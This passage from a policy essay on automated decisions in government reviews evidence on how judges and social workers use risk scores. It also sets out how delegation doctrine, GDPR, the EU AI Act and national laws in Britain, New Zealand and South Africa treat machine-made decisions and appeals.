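The argument that checking is harder than predicting is convincing when the official and the model have the same facts. This is usually so in laboratory studies of criminal risk, where participants read a short description giving the same age and record that the model uses. An official who knows something the model doesn't include has an easier job. If she can see that an employer's letter, which the model wasn't given, explains a claimant's missing wages, she doesn't need to judge whether the model weighed the claimant's age correctly. Field studies are therefore a better test of Green's claim than most of the experiments.

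### A judge with and without the score

In the Wisconsin trial mentioned earlier, researchers gave the Public Safety Assessment to a judge in Dane County in about half of bail hearings, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls this the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The judge chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a signature bond, which does not. The tool's scores for missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes were combined in a fixed formula used to recommend one or the other.

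Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge had not seen the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge had seen it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
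| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it, so most of the agreement did not result from seeing the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed 70% of the recommendations they saw, but in the trial's figures that is the rate of agreement with recommendations the judge had not seen. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without seeing the recommendation.

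Because of selective labels, the researchers could not count the judge's unnecessary cash bails directly, but random assignment still made it possible to compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number N would return to court if released on a signature bond. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these N people without the tool and to 620 with it, the number of unnecessary cash bails falls by 20, from N − 600 to N − 620, whatever N is.

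Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in unnecessary cash bail, in signature bonds that led to trouble, or in the two kinds of error together. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A large language model tested on the same cases also did worse than the judge.

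The main comparison counts an unnecessary cash bail and a missed crime as equally bad. Somebody who would accept many unnecessary bails to prevent one violent crime might prefer the harsher tool. The harshness may also come from the formula rather than the predictions. The formula accounts for how much misconduct a county will tolerate, and a milder version might have closed some of the gap. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge, so it cannot show how other judges would use the same scores.

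### Good overrides and bad ones

Overrides can have no effect on average because good ones cancel out bad ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that a small fraction of judges outperformed a risk tool, also examined how those judges did it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists collected facts from case reports on decisions by 62 judges, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses. The judges who beat the tool were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address is a poor predictor of misconduct.

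Having more facts than the tool is therefore not enough, because judges can use them badly. The sample is small, but the method would suit any agency that records its overrides. The agency could find out which facts its better examiners rely on, teach the others to look for them, and perhaps add some of them to the model.

Virginia courts introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, and Stevenson and Doleac studied who benefited when judges departed from its advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, and that Black defendants received longer sentences. A judge can defend leniency towards a young defendant on grounds other than risk, but cannot defend a longer sentence based on race. A court that relies on overrides to correct a biased tool may add the judges' own bias.

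Green cites evidence from several other American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release people, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The Dane County judge, by contrast, overrode the tool mostly to release people without a deposit. Overrides are evidently not consistently lenient or harsh, so a court cannot predict their effect from another court's experience.

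On average, risk tools seem to have changed little in the courts. A review of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. The review rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias.

Staff who screen reports of child maltreatment with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool have a better record. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a study in which decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and screeners reduced the bias by overriding the tool. Green, who has doubts about oversight, also mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Another study found that the county gave screeners minimal information about how the tool worked, and that they considered it unreliable and made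 a collaborative game of working it out. The smaller racial gap is evidence against the view that officials can only make a model's bias worse, though it doesn't prove that the right families were investigated.

### A randomised trial in child protection

The most encouraging evidence comes from a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30%. For 17 months from November 2020, Grimon and Mills randomized, by household, whether the teams could see a risk score for each of 4,681 children.

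The score ran from 1 to 20 and represented the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. Engineers had fitted the model to about 500,000 records of earlier reports. It used several hundred features but nothing from the new allegation, and most of its predictive power came from the family's history with child protection. The teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of cases.

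Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The proportion of children in the worst 1% of that index fell by about 60%. The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who were in fact coming to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

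Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Workers with the score wrote more about things it did not cover, such as changes in the family's circumstances. They could already look up nearly all the history behind the score, but doing so took time. The score probably gave them a quick summary of the past and let them think more about the new allegation. Most of the gains came from complicated reports, including those where the workers expressed uncertainty.

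The teams may also have made up for the difference between risk and effect discussed earlier. The model predicts which children are likely to enter foster care, while a team can ask whether another visit would help this child now. A family with a long history may already have an active caseworker, and one with no history may have just had its first crisis. The law also prevents the teams from following the score automatically. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child has no history, and a high score cannot justify one if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

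The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the score would have done by itself. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, at a rate similar to that for other low-scoring children. But Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, and the other reductions in disparities between groups were not statistically significant.

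The main result needs a second trial. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a change in the index that large nearly one time in twenty. The researchers chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but they did not decide in advance how to combine them or that they would compare the worst 1%. Hospital visits are also only an indirect measure of maltreatment, and the county is richer than the national average. A trial of a similar tool at another agency found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigations, but the pandemic disrupted it and it was too small to detect effects on the children.

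The Dane County and Colorado results are compatible. In both places the officials could see the facts behind the score and knew things that it left out. But the bail tool summarised nine factors, which a judge can probably take in quickly, while the child-protection score summarised a history that would otherwise have taken up much of the team's few minutes. A score may help more when it saves an official work she would otherwise have to do than when it only offers a second opinion. Two trials cannot prove this, since they also differ in the outcome, the number of people making the decision and much else.

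### Why some officials stop checking

Police in London trusted their machine far more readily than the Dane County judge did. When a live facial recognition system compared passers-by with a watchlist, officers judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were, according to research that Green cites. The officers' task is similar to an examiner's because both must decide whether to act on a machine's output about a person, although face matching doesn't predict that person's future.

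In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector by Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), draws on decades of research on automation bias, much of it outside government. The research suggests that the bias affects experts as much as novices, persists despite rigorous training, and grows worse as systems improve. For example, if only 2% of recommendations are wrong and an examiner sees 20 a day, she meets one error every two and a half days on average, and the correct recommendations in between give her reason to stop checking.

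That research may not describe courts well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools, and in Virginia the tool's advice became less influential over time. Zerilli and colleagues found surprisingly little about automation bias in the literature on automation in public administration. They did find some evidence of a subtler problem, in which officials follow a recommendation when it confirms what they already suspected. An examiner who did this would override many flags and appear independent, but the model would mostly strengthen her prejudices.

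Some officials check a system's output and others don't, probably in part because some have more information to check it against. Colorado's teams read the full allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. An officer in the street has a face, a photograph and perhaps a few seconds, so she has little besides the match to go on.

Examiners also need time to open the file, or they can't use the facts in it. Saxena and Guha studied a child welfare agency for two years and found that caseworkers had to collect data for the algorithms and repair the disruption the algorithms caused, on top of their ordinary work and with limited time and resources. A system meant to save staff time can therefore use up the time they need to check it.

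If the invented agency cuts each review from an hour to six minutes, the cost of reviews falls from €250,000 to €25,000. Every decision still carries an examiner's name, but if examiners confirm every flag, the agency loses €345,000 a year instead of gaining €374,000. That leaves it €719,000 worse off, despite the €225,000 saved on staff.

Blame can push officials in the same direction. An examiner who clears a flagged claim that later proves wrong has caused a loss that her manager can see. If she confirms a wrong flag, her manager may learn of the mistake only if the claimant complains. A judge faces a more extreme version, because a released defendant may commit a crime that reaches the newspapers, while nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have behaved well. This could help explain why many American judges override recommendations to release. Zerilli and colleagues report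 that making people accountable for their decisions seems to reduce automation bias. But if managers hold examiners accountable only for flags they wrongly clear, examiners will learn not to clear any.

### What the official needs

To correct a model, an official needs facts that it lacks, and she should consider them before she sees its output. Colorado does this by having the allegation read out first. Green mentions experiments in which people did better when they committed to a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. Zerilli and colleagues warn that staff tend to dislike systems that force them to pay attention, so a manager who chooses software by user satisfaction may choose the wrong system.

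She also needs to know what the model leaves out and how often it is wrong, in terms that apply to the case in front of her. The invented agency's examiner would find this note more useful than a list of the features that raised the score: "The model flagged this claim because similar claims had errors. It did not use the letters, and 76 of every 100 flagged claims are in order." In simulated trials, warnings about the low accuracy of criminal risk tools appear to have reduced some of the effects of automation bias.

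Clearing a flag should take no more effort than confirming it. If the agency requires a written reason for one, it should require one for the other, and it should give examiners enough time to write either. The software has to let examiners clear a flag or give the claimant more time. Examiners should also learn how their decisions turned out, including the flags they confirmed, because otherwise they can't tell which of their hunches were right.

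Agencies should drop some human checks. Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring people from changing a machine's output on tasks the machine clearly does better, such as calculation, and leaving people the parts that need empathy and judgement. An examiner in the invented agency gains nothing by recalculating a score by hand, and she could spend that time telephoning the claimant.

These conditions will matter even more if software also drafts the decision. Suppose the invented agency's examiners receive a finished letter explaining why a payment must stop, and need only approve it. To reject it, they would have to find the flaw in a fluent argument and write a new letter themselves. The experiments on explanations suggest that many would approve drafts with bad reasoning, though they tested explanations of a model's output rather than complete decisions. The agency could test this by including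 drafts with known mistakes in a trial run and counting how many its examiners catch.

The agency can test the ordinary review in much the same way before it stops anybody's payment. Examiners would decide 500 flagged claims with the usual time limit and screen. A separate team, which doesn't know their decisions, would then investigate all 500 thoroughly. About 380 of the flags would be wrong and 120 right, enough to estimate s and m to within roughly five percentage points. If the examiners clear 70% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, their review is a safeguard. If they clear both kinds at about the same rate, the agency should not let a flag lead to a stopped payment until it has changed what the examiners know, how long they have or what they risk by disagreeing.

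## Legal authority to decide by machine

Suppose the invented agency skips that test. It gives all 5,000 flagged claims to one examiner, who spends two minutes on each and confirms every flag in about a month. Her name is on 5,000 letters stopping payment, 3,800 of them to people whose claims were in order. The statute lets the agency stop a payment only if an authorised officer is satisfied that the claimant is not entitled to it, and a claimant can argue in court that no officer was ever satisfied of this.

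Statutes usually give the power to decide to a person, such as a minister, a judge or an authorised officer, and many of these statutes are older than the systems agencies now use. Countries differ on whether the law allows a system to make such a decision, and in several the law is unsettled.

### When a signature is not a decision

English courts developed two relevant rules, and courts in much of the Commonwealth apply similar ones. One, the rule against improper delegation, bars an official from handing a statutory power to somebody else unless the statute allows it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the Court of Appeal held that the suspension of several London dockers was void because a port manager had ordered it, although the law gave that power to a board.

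Ministers have more freedom to delegate decisions. Under *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), civil servants may act in a minister's name, because ministers can't take thousands of decisions in person and they answer to Parliament for their staff. It is unclear whether a computer program can act for a minister in the same way. Ministers could answer to Parliament for a program too, but a program may not detect that a case is unusual and needs someone more senior.

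In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer had used a template system to produce a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of a debt, including interest. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office then asked for the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no officer had made up his mind to waive the interest. The third thought that agencies should not be able to disown what their systems send people. The majority's approach would help claimants wrongly cut off by a machine, but also harm people to whom a machine had granted something.

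The other rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, that is, to decide in advance to treat every case alike, whatever the person says. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). A ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, reasoning that a department with many applications may have a policy as precise as a rule, provided that it will listen to anyone with something new to say. A department may therefore use a cut-off, but only if something a claimant produces could change the result.

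The examiner's position is closest to *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), which involved both rules. A minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. He had the power to decide otherwise, and the decision went out in his name, but the court quashed it because the agriculture minister had in substance made it. If a score replaces the agriculture minister's objection, the examiner has done much the same thing.

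A claimant would still have to prove that the examiner was not judging each claim for herself. Her agreement with the model is not enough by itself, but she cleared none of these flags even though 76% of them were wrong, which is hard to explain if she was judging independently.

The law lets officials rely on advice, such as a doctor's report, but the advice has to be relevant to the test in the statute. A flag from this model means that about 24 in 100 similar claims are wrong, which can't satisfy an official that this claimant is not entitled. Robodebt had a similar fault, because it treated a person's average income over a year as proof of what they had earned in a particular fortnight. Local Government Lawyer, a British legal site, links this problem to the rule that officials must consider relevant factors and exclude irrelevant ones. Irrelevant factors can enter a model while engineers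 are building it and influence every later decision.

### How much of the decision is automated

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from how much of the decision the machine made. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency can seldom use the first two, because claimants have no contract with it and little freedom to refuse. If it wants to stop payments automatically, it needs a law. (A separate directive, with a similar rule, covers police and criminal courts.)

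An agency may be tempted to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a clerk who presses a button. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines revised in 2018, which they interpreted to mean that a person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The examiner has the authority, but she can hardly consider all the relevant data in two minutes.

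The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave her only an outline. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply because it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a poor score.

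The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling applies fairly well to a public agency that buys scores from a vendor, although it concerned contracts rather than benefits. It applies less well if the agency's own engineers produce the scores, because the claimant can then ask one body about both the score and the decision. Even so, the court considered how the bank used the score in practice, not whether an employee could have ignored it. A court that took the same approach to the invented agency would probably find that the score had decided the 5,000 claims.

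Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with effect from February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition covers decisions with only token human review more clearly than the old text did, but the law no longer prohibits solely automated decisions in principle. An organisation may make significant decisions this way if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British agency could therefore automate a decision based on a claimant's wages more easily than one based on her illness, though many benefit files contain both kinds of data.

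In the United States, *State v. Loomis* (2016) also made the lawful use of a score depend on how much it contributes to the decision. Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, argued that COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not examine its secret formula and because it judged him by what groups of people had done. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see the score but restricted how they use it. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. The report containing the score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

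These conditions are easier to meet in a written decision than in the reasoning behind it. A judge who had already accepted the score could still cite the defendant's record and the seriousness of the offence, and an appeal court would find the independent reasons it required. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### What the decision does to people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly according to their purpose. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, along with many systems used in policing, migration and the courts. Systems that do little to influence a decision are exempt unless they profile individuals. An agency that scores people for fraud is therefore still subject to the Act even if an official signs the final decision.

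Developers must test and document high-risk systems and design them so that people can oversee them, notice automation bias and disregard the output. An agency that uses one must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep logs and, if it is a public body, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. If staff spent a month confirming outputs in two minutes each, the agency would probably be in breach of the oversight duty.

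These duties are not binding yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since February 2025, however, nobody has been allowed to use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use it to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

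The AI Act does not authorise agencies to automate decisions either. Its preamble says that a system may meet the high-risk requirements and still be unlawful under other European or national law. An agency could therefore document its system thoroughly and still have no legal power to automate the decision. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, although such software may harm claimants just as much.

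American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This applies with or without human oversight, so the two-minute examiner would not change the classification. Agencies had a year to introduce tests before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. If they don't comply, they must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. But each agency classifies its own systems, and a claimant can't sue to enforce the memorandum. It doesn't apply to state courts or county welfare offices, where many of the systems described earlier operate.

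In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may usually delegate decisions to their own staff but need clear authority from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. If a vendor's score in practice decides a claim, the claimant could argue that the agency has delegated the decision to the vendor.

South Africa's High Court focused on the people whom automated checks excluded. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with insufficient means. The system vetted applicants by looking for their names in government records, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and by checking their bank accounts, but it made no predictions. It counted applicants as having too much income if their deposits in a month exceeded R624, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative.

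The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the judge declared the database and bank checks invalid because they shut out people who were entitled to the grant, and so breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security (Twala, 2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the social security agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The judge did not base the decision on improper delegation, and declared the checks invalid even though the regulations expressly allowed them.

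Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. The drop overstates the effect of the checks, because the income limit fell from R595 to R350 at the same time. Twala also objected that the regulations gave officials too much discretion when the bank and database checks disagreed, so the ruling does not show a general preference for officials over machines. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley likewise concludes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that the state must monitor them.

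The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury's lawyer argued that any reasonable benefit system needs checks and that no system is perfect, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. He also said the wider changes sought would cost up to R139 billion a year. The Global Center on AI Governance, which the court admitted as an outside adviser, argued that such technology can be harmful and discriminatory without safeguards, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*. The court reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the government can't finish its plan for a successor to the grant until the court rules.

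### Permission from the legislature

A legislature can remove the doubt about delegation by authorising a machine to decide. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgement. Software may therefore apply a fixed income limit, but it may not decide whether a late payslip is excusable. German social security law is more permissive and allows automated decisions unless something in the case calls for an official to deal with it individually.

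In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many of the benefits decisions that the law gives to the minister, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it. This weakens the argument that the department unlawfully delegates decisions to the computer, but the computer must still apply the correct legal test.

Elsewhere in British government the position is much less clear. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, included a project on automated decisions by public bodies in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* explains that these decisions have no specific legal framework, and that nobody has settled whether a public body may lawfully use such a system for a particular statutory function. The commission also thinks that judicial review is poorly suited to examining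 automated decisions. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, it considers this arguably the greatest current challenge in public law. Courts have had few chances to clarify the law. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had recorded 55 tools in administrative decision-making by 2025 and complains of a lack of judicial scrutiny.

New Zealand legislated on automated government decisions before its own review of them had finished. The justice minister asked for the review on 21 April 2026, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) notes that the country had no overarching law on such decisions. Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May. Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* explains that Parliament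 used an urgent procedure that avoided a select committee and public consultation. The Bill became an Act with royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) page.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) explains that the earlier law allowed automation only for certain tasks, so the ministry needed new legislation to automate its discretionary powers. The new Act lets the ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. A decision counts as automated if it is made without "substantial human involvement".

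The planned uses follow simple rules. In a yearly review, the system will continue a benefit if the recipient confirms that her details are correct, and suspend it if she doesn't reply in time. Some cases will go to staff first, including those where the recipient has reported no relevant change for three years. The system will also remove children from a caregiver's benefit when they turn 18, unless the caregiver shows that the child is still in education and not financially independent. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), automated reviews of two benefits for people raising other people's children began on 1 July.

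The ministry has said these changes will not involve generative AI, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). But as the ministry describes it, the power is not limited to fixed rules, so a predictive model might qualify later. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported stronger safeguards and remained concerned that the power was so general.

### The same examiner under each rule

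| Law | What it turns on | The examiner who confirms every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and fettering | Whether an official decided with an open mind | Probably unlawful, if the claimant can prove how she worked |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a significant decision was solely automated | Probably automated, so it needs a law that authorises it |
| EU AI Act | What the system is for | High-risk whatever she does, with an oversight duty from December 2027 |
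| British data law | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Automated, but allowed with safeguards unless it relies on sensitive data |
| New Zealand's 2026 Act | Whether the ministry approved the system | Probably automated, and lawful if approved and within the safeguards |
| South African High Court | Whether the checks shut out eligible people | Her signature would not rescue checks that did |
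| *Loomis* | Whether other reasons support the sentence | A judge who worked like this would need independent reasons |
| US federal memorandum | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | High-impact, but the claimant can't enforce the duties |

Rules that depend on human involvement give agencies a reason to overstate the reviewer's role. In New Zealand, if the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process, its standard requires substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated. This works if the official examines the case, but if she only confirms the result, a biased system could fall outside the safeguards meant for it.

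### Whether to authorise machines expressly

The argument for express authorisation is that agencies without it will often have an official sign decisions that a machine has made, leaving claimants to prove that the official didn't decide. A statute can instead name the decision to be automated, the person responsible and the conditions. It also protects people who receive a favourable decision from a machine, since the agency can't later claim, as the Australian tax office did, that nobody had made a decision.

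A bill proposed by Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, shows what conditions a legislature might attach to automated decisions. It would carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). Its main parts are openness about where agencies automate decisions, human oversight and override for high-risk ones, and a fast right to review (Kate Chaney, 2026).

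The argument against authorizing machine decisions by statute is that doing so can make a weak system lawful without improving it. Once a statute allows a machine to decide, a claimant can no longer argue that the official unlawfully delegated the decision, an argument that needs no evidence about error rates. She must instead show that the system applied the wrong test or violated some other right. The Green Party (2026) opposed New Zealand's law partly because a computer can't assess whether the rules fit a person's situation.

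Even when the law authorises decisions by machine, those decisions can still be unlawful. Australian law already allowed computers to make social security decisions when Robodebt began, but the debts were unlawful. South Africa's regulations permitted the bank checks, and the High Court struck them down. However, South African courts can enforce a constitutional right to social security, which many other courts can't.

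A vaguely worded law may not be enough to authorise decisions by machine. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, largely because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. A legislature that authorises machines to make "any decision" leaves similar choices to the agency.

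A narrow permission avoids much of this. For the invented agency, the law could allow software to suspend a payment when a claimant has ignored two reminders, but forbid it to stop a payment because of a score. The law could also require the agency to publish test results before the power takes effect, and end the power after three years unless the legislature renews it. The examiner would then not need to sign 5,000 letters in a month, and the agency could not lawfully send them based on the flags alone.

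## Notice, reasons and appeal

One of the 3,800 people whom the invented agency cut off by mistake has payslips that would prove her claim. To use them, she has to know that a system picked her out, see the records it used, and get a reason specific enough for the payslips to disprove. She also has to reach someone who can restart her payments, and she needs money to live on until that person decides. A clear explanation does her little good if the only person she can reach by telephone can't change the decision, and a hearing in three months may come too late for her to pay the rent.

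If the agency makes it hard to understand a decision, appeal it or win the appeal, its appeal figures will understate its errors. Suppose 3,800 of its 5,000 decisions are wrong. If half of the people who receive a wrong decision can tell from the letter that it is wrong, 40% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed, the agency reverses 608 decisions, or 12%. It can then report that 88% of its decisions stood, although 76% were wrong.

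### A hearing before the payment stops

In American law, several of these demands go back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. They could object in writing during that time, but could appear in person only at a hearing after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that this denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Justice Brennan reasoned that someone wrongly denied welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits, and that having to find food and rent makes it harder to fight the decision.

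The Court required the city to give recipients adequate notice with reasons, and to let them speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against them before it stopped their payments. Recipients could bring a lawyer, though the city didn't have to provide one. An impartial official had to decide from the evidence at the hearing and state the reasons. Justice Black warned in dissent that if governments can't stop payments quickly, they will take longer to approve them. That delay would hurt new applicants, who aren't yet receiving payments.

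Six years later the Court limited the ruling. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, because these benefits do not depend on need and the decision rests mostly on medical documents. It told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Court gave no formula, but the comparison resembles

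(reduction in the chance of error) × (harm of an error) > cost of the safeguard.

When the invented agency stops payments on flags alone, 76% of the stops are wrong, and each wrong stop causes €400 of harm. A hearing that caught every mistake would prevent an average of 0.76 × €400 = €304 of harm per flagged claim, so it would be worth holding if it cost less than that. The calculation would be very different for a review during which payments continued.

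Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, applied these ideas to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law requires an agency to give people notice and a hearing when it decides their cases, and to give the public notice and a chance to comment when it makes a rule. Citron argued that a programmer who miscodes a policy changes the rule and decides thousands of cases at once, without either safeguard. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing could correct one recipient's payment without anyone noticing that the code would make the same mistake for the next recipient.

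Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and she wanted hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output. Her proposals suit coded rules best, because a lawyer can compare the rule in the audit trail with the statute. For a model trained on past records, the trail can record the inputs, the version of the model, the score and the cut-off. A lawyer can use these to find an error such as a wrong wage figure, but has no written rule to compare with the statute.

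### Who finds out that a system was used

People can ask for an audit trail only if they suspect there is one. The Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) offers some evidence on how often they do. The Defender, which handles complaints against French public bodies, has received few about algorithms. The office thinks this is because people can't directly see the automation or any bias in it, so they complain about the result instead. The low number could also mean that there are few problems, though the office doesn't interpret it that way, and some of the complaints it did receive pointed to faults that might affect everyone in a system.

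French law is stricter about notice than most. Since 2016, when an algorithm makes or helps to make a decision about an individual, the agency has had to say so in the decision. On request, it must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed, and how it weighted them in that person's case. Both duties apply even if an official signs the decision. If people rarely learn of the automation even under this law, they probably learn of it less often elsewhere.

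Sometimes neither the applicant nor the official knows whether a model flagged the case. British staff who decide on requests for Universal Credit advances don't know which requests the model referred. This keeps the score from influencing their judgement, but it also means they can't tell an applicant about it. The department could have someone else add the information to the letter after the decision. Auditors found that people in Rotterdam couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Reliable figures on this are scarce, partly because a survey would first have to tell people that a system had scored them.

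### What can count as a reason

Suppose the invented agency's model is a table of points. A missing payslip adds 4 points, a new employer 3 and a change in rent 2, and the model flags any claim that scores 7 or more. One claimant has all three features and scores 9. The agency could explain her score in several ways.

An agency could list the factors behind a decision, as American lenders must do when they refuse credit. The list would show the person affected what the model used, but not which factor mattered enough to change the result. With a more complex model, the list can also depend on the method used to measure each factor's contribution.

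The agency could instead tell her what change would have altered the result. With the payslip, she would have scored 5 and not been flagged. Without the new employer, she would have scored 6 and also not been flagged, but without the change in rent she would have scored 7 and still been flagged. Two different answers are true, and the payslip is the useful one because she can do something about it. A model with hundreds of inputs may have thousands of such answers, and the agency chooses which to give.

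The notice could instead describe the procedure: the agency adds points for certain recorded features, selects every claim with at least 7 points, and has an examiner read the file. This would help a claimant check whether the agency followed its own rules, for example whether an examiner read her file. But a description that is the same for everyone won't reveal a mistake in her data.

A missing payslip or a new job can explain why the agency picked a claimant's case, but neither is a reason to stop paying her, because neither makes her claim wrong. To stop the payment, the agency needs more than a score. It needs a fact about her case, such as "your employer reported €1,400 for March and you declared €900". She can answer this by showing that €500 of the March wages was back pay for January.

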